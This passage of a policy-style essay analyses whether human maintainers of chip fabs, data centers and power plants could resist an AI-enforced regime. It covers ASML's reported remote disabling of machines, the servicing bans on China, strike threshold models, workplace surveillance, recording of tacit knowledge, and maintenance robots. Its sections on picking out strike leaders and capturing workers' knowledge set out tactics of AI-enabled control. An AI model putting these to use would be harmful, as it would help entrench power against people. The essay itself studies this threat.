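| 10% of human capital, through dismissals | Down 0.2 standard deviations | The reduction persisted |
| 10% of physical capital, through bombing | Down 0.05 standard deviations | The reduction did not persist |

Losing people therefore did four times as much damage at first as losing the same share of buildings and equipment, and the damage lasted much longer. A regime might likewise find it easier to replace wrecked machines than engineers who had gone abroad. Chip companies already recruit across borders.

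But these scientists did not choose to withhold their work. Their work was also research, and a regime that only wanted to keep its present computers running could do without many discoveries. Waldinger's figures also don't measure what happens when experts stay and work half-heartedly. That might do less harm than losing them, because they would still produce something, or more, because they would occupy posts that willing people could fill and go on advising the government. If Powers is right, Heisenberg did more to obstruct a German bomb by staying than he could have by emigrating.

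### When a regime could not tell

Holding back works best when the ruler has few substitutes for an expert, cannot easily check the expert's results, and has no rival team to compare them with. An EUV engineer would be hard to replace, but routine maintenance is easy to check. Data center operators can see whether a repaired server works, and they record how long repairs take. If one crew took three days for a job that other crews finished in one, a manager would notice without knowing anything about servers. Maintainers could hide a slowdown from such comparisons only if most crews slowed down together, which would require the coordination that hidden resistance is supposed to avoid.

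Maintainers would have more room to hold back when a fault was rare, because the regime would have no similar repairs to compare theirs with. The regime might also ask them which of their jobs robots could take over, and how soon. They would know more about this than anyone else, and they would have good reason to exaggerate the difficulty. If the regime believed them, it might delay building their replacements, much as Germany gave up on a bomb in 1942. Exaggerating would stop working once another country ran a data center without technicians, or once AI systems had learned enough of the maintainers' tacit knowledge to give a second opinion.

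## Equipment makers' engineers and the remote disabling of chipmaking tools

Some of the people a fab would find hardest to replace work for its equipment suppliers. The field service engineers who repair its EUV machines take their orders from ASML in the Netherlands, and other equipment makers also station staff in their customers' fabs. If one of these companies recalled its engineers or disabled its machines from abroad, production could stop even if none of the fab's own workers went on strike.

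### What a fab can't do for itself

An EUV machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, turning the tin into a plasma hotter than 200,000 degrees Celsius. Mirrors direct the plasma's light to the wafer. Tin gradually dirties the mirror nearest the plasma, so engineers have to clean or replace it. They also realign parts that have drifted, install software updates and trace faults.

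Chipmaking tools need almost constant maintenance, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis of a bill before the US Congress. ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of other chipmaking tools, keep full-time staff at fabs to calibrate machines and replace parts.

Estimates of how long the machines would last without this care are vague. Anonymous sources in a Bloomberg story reprinted by the Taipei Times (2024) said that EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts, but the story gives no timeframe. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the foreign tools in China's most advanced fabs to be inoperable within a year if servicing stops. Those fabs use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, which are older and simpler, so an EUV machine might well fail sooner.

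The fab also relies on outsiders for parts, software and data. In an EUV machine, the German company Carl Zeiss supplies the mirrors, ASML's subsidiary Cymer develops the light source, and ASML writes the software. ASML had shipped more than 200 EUV machines by 2024, so its engineers have seen many faults that an individual chipmaker has not.

Under joint service contracts with ASML, customers such as TSMC do part of the routine maintenance themselves. Samsung has a data-sharing platform that lets equipment makers diagnose faults remotely. If ASML's engineers left, TSMC's staff could probably keep many machines going until they ran out of a part or met a fault they didn't understand.

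### The reported off switch

ASML and TSMC have ways to disable TSMC's EUV machines if China invades Taiwan, according to Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024). The claim comes from anonymous sources. Two of them said US officials had privately raised fears about an invasion with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments. Two others said ASML had assured Dutch officials it could disable the machines remotely. The sources also said the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion.

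ASML, TSMC and the Dutch foreign ministry declined to comment on the story, and three parts of the US government did not reply. The closest to a public confirmation came from Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, who had told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factory "non-operable." But Liu attributed this to TSMC's constant need for foreign materials, spare parts and software, which would be a problem for an invader even if nobody could disable the tools remotely.

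The story leaves open who could give the order, whether ASML would need a government's permission, and whether anyone could restart the machines afterwards. The last question matters most for leverage, because if ASML could restart the machines, it could offer to do so in return for a concession, much as strikers offer to go back to work. It couldn't make that offer if the damage were permanent, just as the saboteurs in occupied Belgium couldn't.

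A threat to disable the machines might deter an invader who wanted Taiwan's fabs. But like a fab strike, it would put little pressure on a regime that already had plenty of working chips.

### After the American engineers left in 2022

In October 2022, the US government barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a license. Within days, the American toolmakers KLA and Lam Research began pulling staff out of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of NAND storage chips. ASML told its employees in the United States to stop serving Chinese customers. These withdrawals are the closest there has been to a test of what happens when equipment makers' engineers leave an advanced fab.

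YMTC kept producing chips, and the chips kept improving. NAND chips store more data when they have more layers of memory cells. In late 2022, the research firm TechInsights found a YMTC chip with 232 layers, which was among the most advanced in the world. YMTC must have developed that chip before the engineers left, so the new chip TechInsights found in early 2025, with about 270 active layers, is stronger evidence of improvement. By then the company had around a tenth of the world market.

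The withdrawal of the engineers still hurt YMTC. Washington put the company on a trade blacklist in December 2022, and its expansion slowed. State-backed investors gave it about $7 billion in new capital. Nobody can say how much of the trouble came from losing the engineers, because YMTC lost access to new American machines at the same time and memory prices were collapsing.

The test was also milder than a complete withdrawal. ChinaTalk points out that ASML and Tokyo Electron could still service their tools in advanced Chinese fabs. The American companies could still supply Chinese fabs that made older chips. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA earned a combined $19 billion in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. NAND production also does not need EUV machines, so YMTC's survival is weak evidence of how TSMC would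 manage without ASML.

China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, faced a similar test in making processors for phones and AI servers. It had no EUV machines, because the Netherlands does not let ASML sell them to China. But in 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor that SMIC had made by exposing each wafer several times on DUV machines. TSMC had reached that generation about five years earlier. SMIC made this advance without American engineers, but it used Dutch machines that ASML was still allowed to maintain.

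Chinese toolmakers have filled some of the gaps. According to ChinaTalk, their machines for etching wafers and depositing thin layers of material are at or near the standard that advanced chips require, though China would struggle to make enough of these machines quickly. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese toolmakers now outsell KLA in both fields, but that is a modest achievement because KLA specializes in inspection equipment.

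Chinese lithography is much further behind. Potkin, in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, reports that a state-owned company in Shanghai has begun mass-producing an advanced type of DUV machine. It planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, whereas James puts ASML's output at 130 a year. The Chinese machines need more testing and are still far from matching ASML's, but they would give Chinese chipmakers a fallback if ASML's engineers had to leave.

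### Congress turns to servicing

American lawmakers spent much of 2026 trying to stop ASML's engineers from servicing essential chipmaking tools in China. The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in April, would press allied countries to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment. According to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), the first version would have banned selling or servicing the most essential tools anywhere in China, except at fabs under American or allied control. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. If they refused, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' machines, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026).

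The Dutch government has fought the US bill to curb ASML's sales to China. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). Congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense bill, but by then negotiators had softened its servicing ban to a requirement that ASML get American permission to service restricted tools in China (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). On December 8, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego found the ASML bill too broad and thought it might have to wait until the new year.

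A servicing ban might achieve less than its supporters hope, because most of the engineers would stay in China. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire Chinese engineers for their work there, sometimes through Chinese subcontractors. ChinaTalk expects that if the companies left, fabs would hire these engineers directly and pay them more. The fabs would lose the few specialists who travel from the Netherlands for difficult jobs.

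Spare parts would be a bigger problem than labor. For instance, the lasers in DUV machines wear out, and they usually come from Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton. A Beijing company might be able to supply replacements, and unauthorized copies of parts are common in the industry. But ChinaTalk concludes that nobody really knows how Chinese fabs would cope, and that losing ASML's machines could stop advanced chipmaking in China for some years. The 150-day deadline would at least give the fabs time to stock up.

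An AI-enforced regime could be in the same position if a foreign equipment maker cut it off. The local engineers would then be the only people left who understood the machines, so each would have more bargaining power. The regime could pay them well, as ChinaTalk expects Chinese fabs to do, or hold them under guard, as Stalin did with his aircraft designers, but they still couldn't make a part that only Zeiss knows how to make.

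### Former ASML engineers and China's EUV prototype

China is also trying to do without ASML. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in a secret Shenzhen laboratory had built a working prototype of an EUV machine. Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*, which retells the Reuters investigation, says the team finished it in early 2025. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and generated EUV light, but it had not yet made a working chip.

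Two people with direct knowledge of the project told Reuters that the team included former ASML engineers, who had reverse-engineered the company's machines. Recruiters particularly wanted Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired, and some recruits worked under false names. heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* names Lin Nan, a former head of light source technology at ASML, as a recruit and cites a source who said the prototype would have been impossible without such people.

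These accounts, like Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025), all rely on the same Reuters investigation, so they do not confirm one another. Other evidence supports part of the story. Lin's team in Shanghai has published research on EUV light sources, so at least one former ASML expert is openly working on the technology in China. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed in October 2026 that China is developing its own EUV lithography. The evidence that former ASML staff helped is therefore fairly good, but the claim that they were indispensable depends on one anonymous source.

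The project also shows how a government can record tacit knowledge. About 100 recent graduates take apart and rebuild components, some from old ASML machines, while a camera over each desk films them. They earn bonuses when they succeed. ASML's contracts forbid former employees to share its secrets, but the company has trouble enforcing them abroad. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer, who then filed for bankruptcy and still operates in Beijing.

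Even with this help, China remains years from a useful machine. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. The optics are a particular weakness, because China has not matched Zeiss's mirrors. In October 2026, a Shanghai start-up showed a separate 15-watt EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts it three to five years from mass production. The light sources in ASML's commercial machines produce several hundred watts. A weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer, so a fab that used it would produce far fewer chips.

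Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told ASML executives in 2026 that the US government believed a real ASML machine could already be operating in China, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). ASML denied it. If Lutnick were right, the machine's condition would be valuable evidence of how long one can run without its maker's support.

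### Whose leverage is it?

Companies and governments made the decisions in all these disputes. The engineers who left YMTC in 2022 were following a law and their employers' instructions, whatever they thought of China's government. Anyone who refused had to give something up. For example, Gerald Yin, the American founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, stayed with his company and later gave up his US citizenship. If ASML can disable its machines remotely, it can do so without the consent of the 10,000 people in its customer support organization.

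The companies may not want to use this power. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, and its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster. The American government wants to use it to stay ahead of China in chips and AI. The MATCH Act has no provision for restoring servicing if China frees political prisoners or limits surveillance. An equipment maker or its government could set such terms for an AI-enforced regime, but the present dispute gives little reason to expect that either would.

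But a regime would need far longer to replace a company that makes EUV machines than to replace its engineers. China's EUV effort began around 2019, so if it produces chips between 2028 and 2030, replacing ASML will have taken 9 to 11 years. Installed AI chips may last five to seven years, which would give a regime time to train new engineers but perhaps not to replace ASML. The engineers would therefore have much more leverage if their employer and its government took their side.

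Engineers can also weaken their employer's position by leaving. An ASML veteran who joins a rival may earn a great deal, but the skills she passes on bring the regime closer to managing without ASML and her former colleagues.

All of this depends on the equipment maker being outside the regime's control. A regime that ruled the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, Taiwan and the United States would control nearly every important supplier, and no foreign government could order the suppliers' engineers home. The engineers could still refuse to work, but they would face the same police as everyone else. A regime would not have to conquer these countries if their governments were willing to keep it supplied.

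A regime could also settle for older chips. These need more electricity for the same work, but the regime could probably supply it. If enforcement used at most 2% of the American grid's power with current chips, it would use at most 6% with chips that needed three times as much. SMIC has made usable 7-nanometer processors without EUV machines, though for now it still needs DUV machines from ASML. Old lithography machines are easier to keep running because more people know how to repair them and second-hand parts are available. In October 2025, buyers in China could still bid for used ASML equipment at auction.

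## Whether AI monitoring and deskilling weaken workers before robots replace them

A regime that can't yet replace its maintainers with robots might still use AI to weaken them. It could watch them closely enough to stop a strike before it starts, record what they know, or guide untrained people through their work. It could also cut their number until the few who remain are cheap to buy off or easy to threaten. Employers and researchers have already tried parts of each approach, though under laws that an AI-enforced regime could ignore.

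### Finding the people who would start a strike

Whether a strike spreads can depend on one or two people. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before she will. Strikes are one of the paper's examples, because being one of only a few strikers is dangerous, especially for workers who are easy to dismiss.

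Suppose ten technicians have strike thresholds from 0 to 9, where a threshold is the number of others who must walk out before that technician will. The technician with threshold 0 walks out first, the one with threshold 1 follows her, and so on until all ten are out. Now suppose the regime arrests the technician with threshold 1 the night before. The first technician still walks out, but nobody follows, because the next most willing technician needs to see two people out and sees only one. The strike stops at one person even though the nine remaining technicians are as willing as they were before the arrest.

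Whom the regime arrests matters a lot. If it arrested the technician with threshold 7 instead, seven people would still strike. It also doesn't need to arrest anyone if it can make an early mover slightly more cautious. In Granovetter's example, a riot of 100 people shrinks to one rioter when he replaces the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2.

A strike is much more likely to survive an arrest if more than one worker has each threshold. Suppose two technicians have threshold 0, two have threshold 1, and so on up to two with threshold 4. If the regime arrested any one of the ten, the other nine would still strike. A union or a strike fund could produce a group like this by making people willing to act earlier. The model treats thresholds as fixed, but an arrest may anger people enough to lower theirs. The French miners of 1941 made the release of arrested colleagues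 one of their demands.

To use this weakness, a regime would have to know who the early movers are. Amazon has looked for similar warning signs in whole workplaces. Documents leaked in 2020 describe a "heatmap" that ranked stores at Whole Foods, which Amazon owns, by their risk of unionizing. The ranking drew on staff turnover, calls to human resources and safety violations. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 142 documents on union drives at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University. It found that employers spied on private Facebook groups, used cameras and software to keep workers apart, and scheduled union supporters into different stores.

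*Weaponizing the Workplace* (Wiggin 2025) studies Amazon's campaign against a union at its warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, mainly through 42 interviews with workers. The American Prospect (2025) reports that the company used the devices that direct people's work to ask them questions, which workers believed were meant to gauge their sympathy for the union. If they were right, the questions were a crude measure of thresholds.

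None of this proves that surveillance stops strikes. The leak shows what Amazon measured but not whether its predictions were right. Reiber and colleagues chose to leave out employers' side, and the lead author helped organize workers at Boston University. The Bessemer workers rejected the union in 2021 and 2022, but they might have done so without surveillance. Workers at an Amazon warehouse in New York won union recognition in 2022 under similar monitoring, though they have not won a contract. Monitoring can also give people a reason to organize. In Bessemer, workers approached the union after intense micromanagement during the pandemic.

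A regime would start with much of the monitoring equipment already in place. In a 2024 survey of American workers, 69% reported some electronic monitoring at work, including 45% who reported cameras, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2026).

This kind of surveillance mainly weakens coordination, one of the four conditions of leverage. It doesn't make workers easier to replace, so the regime loses a technician it needs with each arrest.

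### Catching slow work

Monitoring could also expose the hidden slowdowns that workers turn to when striking is too dangerous. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing*, by Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), describes their APEX system for a cleanroom at Harvard, where people make tiny devices with some of the same techniques as a chip factory. The user wears a headset that films what she sees and can track her hands and eyes. AI models identify which step of the procedure she has reached and warn her about mistakes. In tests on four serious errors in plasma etching, such as entering the wrong settings or stopping too early, the system recognized and helped correct them with an average accuracy of 96%.

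The researchers designed APEX to help its users, but a manager could use the same recordings to see who takes too long. In the earlier example of hidden effort, the engineer would do her best only if holding back raised her risk of punishment by more than 10 percentage points. A headset that could tell carelessness from bad luck might easily raise the risk that much on a standard procedure. It would be less useful on a rare fault, because the AI would have no correct procedure to compare her work with.

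Workers also learn to fool the systems that watch them. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues, 2026) draws on 37 interviews with 17 managers from food and grocery delivery platforms. Couriers had faked their locations, opened duplicate accounts and rejected jobs in the hope that the software would raise the fee. Managers often discovered these tricks by luck, and one said it could take a week or two to notice a problem. But the platforms then closed the gaps, so couriers who beat the system also helped to improve it. One manager said a strike just before Valentine's Day cost about "13k" and called that "peanuts".

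Couriers are much easier to replace than most maintainers, and they know less about the software than data center technicians might know about their own equipment. Even so, *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), which draws on interviews and Reddit posts from workers in many industries, finds similar limits. Complaining to each other and finding technical workarounds did little to protect workers from intrusive monitoring. Gaming the measures may preserve some room to work slowly, but it is a poor substitute for being able to organize.

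### Recording what workers know

Tacit knowledge gives workers leverage because their employer loses access to it when they leave. APEX weakens this leverage by recording experts as they work and matching each part of the recording to a step in the written procedure. It can then show a beginner how an expert handled the wafer and what she was looking at. Chinese engineers who copy EUV components already work under cameras for a similar purpose.

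AI may also be able to extract knowledge that experts can't put into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can infer how experts make decisions from examples of what the experts did, and then help teach that knowledge to novices. An expert who refused to be interviewed could still lose leverage if the regime had kept records of her decisions.

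One person keeping quiet would not be enough either. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025) tested an AI agent that questioned simulated employees to reconstruct undocumented company information. It recovered 94.9% of that information, often without speaking to the person it came from, because colleagues had picked up pieces of it. However, the agent only had to describe tables of company data, which is very different from fixing a laser. Maintainers who disliked the regime would also have good reason to lie, which the simulated employees did not.

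Power companies have a more ordinary reason to record expertise, since their senior staff retire. *Expert Mind* (2026) describes an experimental system that turns interviews, documents and recordings of experts thinking aloud into an assistant that colleagues can question. The paper only proposes a way to measure how faithfully the system preserves what an expert knows, so it is better evidence that companies want such systems than that they can build ones that work.

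Records have already helped an employer during a strike. According to Reiber and colleagues, graduate workers at Boston University were easier to replace when they stopped work because the university had access, through its teaching software, to much of the course material they had created in their normal work.

Recording what workers know makes them easier to replace, and this is hard to reverse because workers who have worn headsets for a year can't take the recordings back when they go on strike. They have more leverage before the recording starts, when they can refuse to take part or demand something in return. Afterwards, their advantage is mainly in handling machines and faults that are newer than the recordings.

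### Guiding a beginner's hands

A regime would gain most from these records if AI could use them to guide untrained people through repairs. Several experiments have tested how well AI guides beginners in physical work. *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (Frederiksen, 2026) had 20 people fix a simple electrical box by talking to an animated robot face. *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025) compared AI guidance with paper instructions and with no help. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), ten people tried to make bacteria produce a protein, half of them with AI. The largest trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete a complex laboratory workflow.

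| Study | Task | Success with AI | Success without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frederiksen | Connecting four wires correctly | 95% | Not tested |
| *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* | Short physical tasks, first attempt | 70% | 20%, or 29% with paper instructions |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | Three-day experiment, first attempt | 60% | 20% |
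| Hong and colleagues | Eight-week workflow | 5.2% | 6.6% |

AI helped a great deal with short tasks but made no significant difference to whether people finished the long one. The three-day result rests on three successes against one, so the eight-week trial deserves much more weight. Its participants had no human guidance and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The AI often gave wrong answers about which materials to order, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants with AI got further through the steps of each task, and more of them grew cells successfully (69% against 55%), though that last difference could be due to chance.

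The trial probably understates what a regime could do, because it used AI models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date, and nobody had recorded an expert doing the work. Lin and colleagues did record experts, and beginners using APEX then etched wafers as productively as a typical experienced user. The beginners also produced a film of the right thickness on their first attempt, while those with only a manual often failed. But these were standard procedures on working machines, and an engineer who has to find out why a machine has stopped has no standard procedure to follow.

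Expertise still matters when something breaks. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) measured how well people acted on requests for help with robot failures. Over 1,302 trials, experts succeeded 76% of the time and novices 48%. The gap was widest in hardware repair, where experts' odds of success were about 13 times those of novices given the same request. A regime would therefore need people with expertise as well as clear instructions.

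Even modest help from AI could decide a dispute if the timing was close. Suppose a strike by cooling technicians would start to reduce the regime's computing capacity after two months (*H*), the workers can hold out for four months (*W*), and replacements need six months of training (*R*). The workers can then force a concession. But if AI guidance lets soldiers do the essential repairs after one month, the strike fails even without robots. Guidance would make less difference in a strike at a power station, where replacements would have to be ready within days, or in a strike by EUV engineers, which a regime with plenty of working chips could outlast anyway.

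The APEX guide relies on AI models that run in the cloud, so a regime trying to restart a data center that had shut down would need a copy of the guide running somewhere else.

Guided novices can also refuse to work, as Northern Ireland's power station managers threatened to do in 1974. But a novice who follows instructions from a headset has little individual leverage, because another novice can put on the headset and replace her. The regime would still need people to do the physical work, but it would run out of them only if much of the population refused. Such a refusal would be closer to the mass disobedience Gene Sharp had in mind than to a strike by a few indispensable engineers.

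### When skills fade

People who rely on AI may also lose the ability to work without it. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible growths on the screen as she works.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported that Polish doctors had become worse at finding precancerous growths on their own after their clinics introduced AI to help detect them. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study covered 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 procedures done without AI. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after. Differences in the patients or the season might explain part of the fall, because the study only compared one period with another.

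A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used AI. They counted procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
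| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they had AI was statistically significant. They kept no clear benefit afterwards, so the AI had helped them without teaching them much. But AI can evidently teach some tasks, since beginners in *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* who started with AI guidance later succeeded 67% of the time without it. Whether AI erodes existing skill remains uncertain, though the result for experienced doctors is precise enough to make a decline as large as the Polish one unlikely.

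If maintainers did lose skills, it might not help the regime. Bainbridge (1983) argues in *Ironies of Automation* that the more advanced an automatic control system is, the more crucial the human contribution may be. Designers automate the easy parts and leave people to handle the rest. Operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual, after months with little practice. Bainbridge worried that early automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later generations would not have. A regime's untrained operators might manage routine work but be unable to handle a serious failure.

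Her argument gives a regime good reason to keep some experts and keep training them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes the same point about people who monitor automation, that without skills they wouldn't know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over. The few who kept their skills would be harder to replace than before, and the regime would depend on them most during a breakdown.

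However, Bainbridge was writing about control systems that could not diagnose unfamiliar faults. AI that could diagnose them would need people only for the physical repair. Deskilling can also hurt both the regime and the workers. If nobody can restart a failed cooling system, the regime loses its computers, and the technicians cannot offer to restart it in exchange for concessions.

Bainbridge also describes a plant where managers had to stay through the night shift because the operators, who wanted to use their skills, switched the process to manual control when left alone. An AI supervisor would monitor every shift, so operators would have no unsupervised time to do this.

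### Buying or threatening the few who remain

As AI takes over more of the work, the regime can spend more on each person it still needs. It could also exploit differences in pay. In *How Does Wage Inequality Affect the Labor Movement?*, Biasi, Cullen and colleagues drew on a reform that made Wisconsin teachers' pay more unequal, an experiment during the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, and another with union organizers. They conclude that inequality weakens unions, partly because the workers who can bargain best on their own withdraw their support. A maintainers' strike would need those workers most. Unequal bonuses also split Samsung's largest union, though the workers who left were those who received less.

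A regime may need to make concessions only briefly. During the Bessemer campaign, Amazon eased its enforcement of work quotas and stopped automatically dismissing people who missed them, according to The American Prospect. Reiber and colleagues warn that a company able to predict where a union might form could offer small improvements there and withdraw them once the risk had passed. In the threshold model, a short-lived improvement is enough if it makes one early mover wait.

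The number of workers the regime must pay to stay loyal depends on how many it can do without. Suppose a data center has 50 technicians but needs only 10 to keep its enforcement computers running. Paying 10 of them an extra $200,000 a year each to stay loyal would cost $2 million a year, and the site would fail only if at least 41 technicians refused to work. If automation later cut the staff to 12 while the site still needed 10, three refusals would be enough to make it fail.

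The regime's threats are also limited by how many technicians it can spare. It could jail a few organizers from the larger workforce with little effect, but jailing three technicians from the smaller one would stop the computers just as surely as a strike by the same three. The small group could also agree on a plan more easily, although an informer among the 12 would know everyone involved. Shrinking the workforce therefore weakens the workers' leverage while the regime has people to spare and strengthens it once there are none, unless AI guidance lets the regime bring in outsiders. A careful regime would keep more technicians than it needed until robots or well-guided novices could replace them.

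## How much maintenance robots do today in data centers, fabs and power plants

Maintenance includes moving things, operating machines, diagnosing faults and repairing them. Automation has gone much further in the first three than in the fourth. In late 2026, the position is roughly this:

| Work | Data centers | Fabs | Power plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | People, with some trials of robot carts | Automatic for wafers | Automatic for most fuel |
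| Operating | Mostly software | Mostly software | Remote at many dams, wind farms and solar parks; staff on shift at nuclear and most large gas and coal plants |
| Diagnosing | AI for common faults | AI, with help from equipment makers' engineers | Sensors, drones and inspection robots, with people judging the results |
| Repairing | People, with supervised robot trials | People, with robots for a few routine jobs | Nearly all by hand |

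### Moving, operating and diagnosing

In most fabs built since the early 2000s, automated vehicles on ceiling rails carry sealed boxes of wafers from one machine to the next. Data centers have had less reason to automate transport, because a rack of servers may stay in one place for years. In 2023, Meta was testing motorized carts that could move loaded racks weighing up to 1,500 kilograms, according to TechRadar's *Facebook is trialing robots that can autonomously move massive computer racks*.

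Software also does most of the routine work of running equipment. In a fab, it chooses the settings for each batch and corrects machines that drift. Samsung plans to use more than 50,000 GPUs from the chip designer Nvidia to analyze, predict and optimize its production in real time. Nvidia describes simulated copies of Samsung's fabs that help predict when equipment will need maintenance. A good prediction lets the fab schedule the repair for a convenient time, but someone still has to do the repair.

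Google's AI can identify the faulty part in a server, but a technician has to replace it or plug it back in.

### Plugging a connector back in

Much of the research on data center repair concerns the transceiver, a small plug-in device that turns electrical signals into light for an optical cable. A single network switch can hold dozens of them. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, describe what Microsoft's technicians do when a link fails. They first pull the transceiver out, wait a few seconds and push it back in, which works surprisingly often. If the fault returns, they clean the transceiver and the end of the cable. After that they replace the transceiver, then the cable, and finally the switch or network card.

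People did most of this work by hand in 2024. Repairs usually took days, though technicians finished urgent ones in hours. Hong and colleagues rank automation from level 0, where technicians do everything, to level 4, where robots do every repair without supervision. They were still working on levels 1 and 2, where people operate or supervise the machines, and thought a fully self-maintaining data center was "many years away."

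Their prototypes handle the first two repairs. One robot unplugs and replugs the transceiver. Another separates it from the cable, inspects and cleans both, and puts them back together. The whole job takes a few minutes. The robots can inspect eight fibers in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person. They request human help if they can't get the parts clean, and they do not lay new cables.

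The hardest part is reaching a transceiver without disturbing the cables around it. In *Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments Using 3D Scene Understanding*, Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues tested a robot that photographs the cables, builds a 3D model of them and plans which ones to push aside. It succeeded in 92.6% of 1,000 simulated scenes and 83.3% of 30 real trials. The real switch had only one row of cables, and most failures happened at its edges, where the cables were most tightly bunched.

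Progress since then is harder to measure. Microsoft's *CRAFT*, a page about its data center robotics team, describes a robot that removes and replaces every connector on the switch of a GB200, a recent Nvidia AI system. It also describes a pair of arms, one of which parts the cables with a tool like a chopstick while the other inserts the transceiver. Microsoft reports a high success rate for the connectors but gives no figure.

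In *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026), He, Laufer and colleagues at the chipmaker Analog Devices built a small mock-up of a data center's cable panel and trained a robot arm to unplug a cable, clean its end and plug it back in. The arm learned from about 100 human-guided demonstrations of each phase. The best version grasped and reinserted the connector in 76% of 48 trials, compared with 36% for a version with a single camera. These trials used the easiest setting, with no other cables on the panel, because the two-fingered gripper was too clumsy to work among them.

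He and colleagues note that data centers need to be available more than 99.99% of the time, which allows less than an hour of downtime a year. Individual repairs can fail more often than that, because a robot that fails to replug a cable may leave just one link out of service until a technician finishes the job. But a robot can also damage a neighboring cable, so a regime could not leave robots unsupervised around its computers just because they usually succeed.

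The largest known trials are at Meta. *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (Abdullahi 2026) summarizes a WIRED investigation that included interviews with current and former Meta workers. Meta is testing robots from three manufacturers to swap network cables, restart servers, reseat hardware and cut power to equipment. Two robots with two arms each have been practicing cabling in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. After more than a year, they were still slower than technicians and worked under supervision.

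One Meta worker told WIRED that a cable-swapping robot, if it worked, could remove up to 80% of the workload in some roles. An 80% cut across a whole team of 50 would leave work for only 10 people.

A regime could also make the robots' job easier by changing the hardware. Microsoft's data centers contain tens of different transceiver designs, with grips of different shapes, colors and stiffness. Hong and colleagues recommend reducing this variety. A government that ordered its own servers could require one transceiver design with a large handle and plenty of space around it. Robots would then need less dexterity, though replacing all the older equipment would take years.

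### A robot for cleaning etching machines

Fabs have gone slightly further than data centers, because at least one repair robot is already in regular use. In December 2024 the toolmaker Lam Research introduced Dextro, a robotic arm on a mobile base that helps maintain plasma etching machines. Lam said in its announcement, carried by Semiconductor Digest, that several advanced fabs were already using it.

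Dextro installs parts that wear out and cleans polymer from the walls of the etching chamber. Technicians previously needed heavy breathing gear for the cleaning, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lam Research unveils Dextro, a maintenance robot for fabs*. A Lam executive quoted in Plant Services' *Maintenance Mindset* says the robot is more precise than people working alone. Lam sells the robot, so this is weak evidence, but a machine could plausibly place parts in the same position more consistently than a person.

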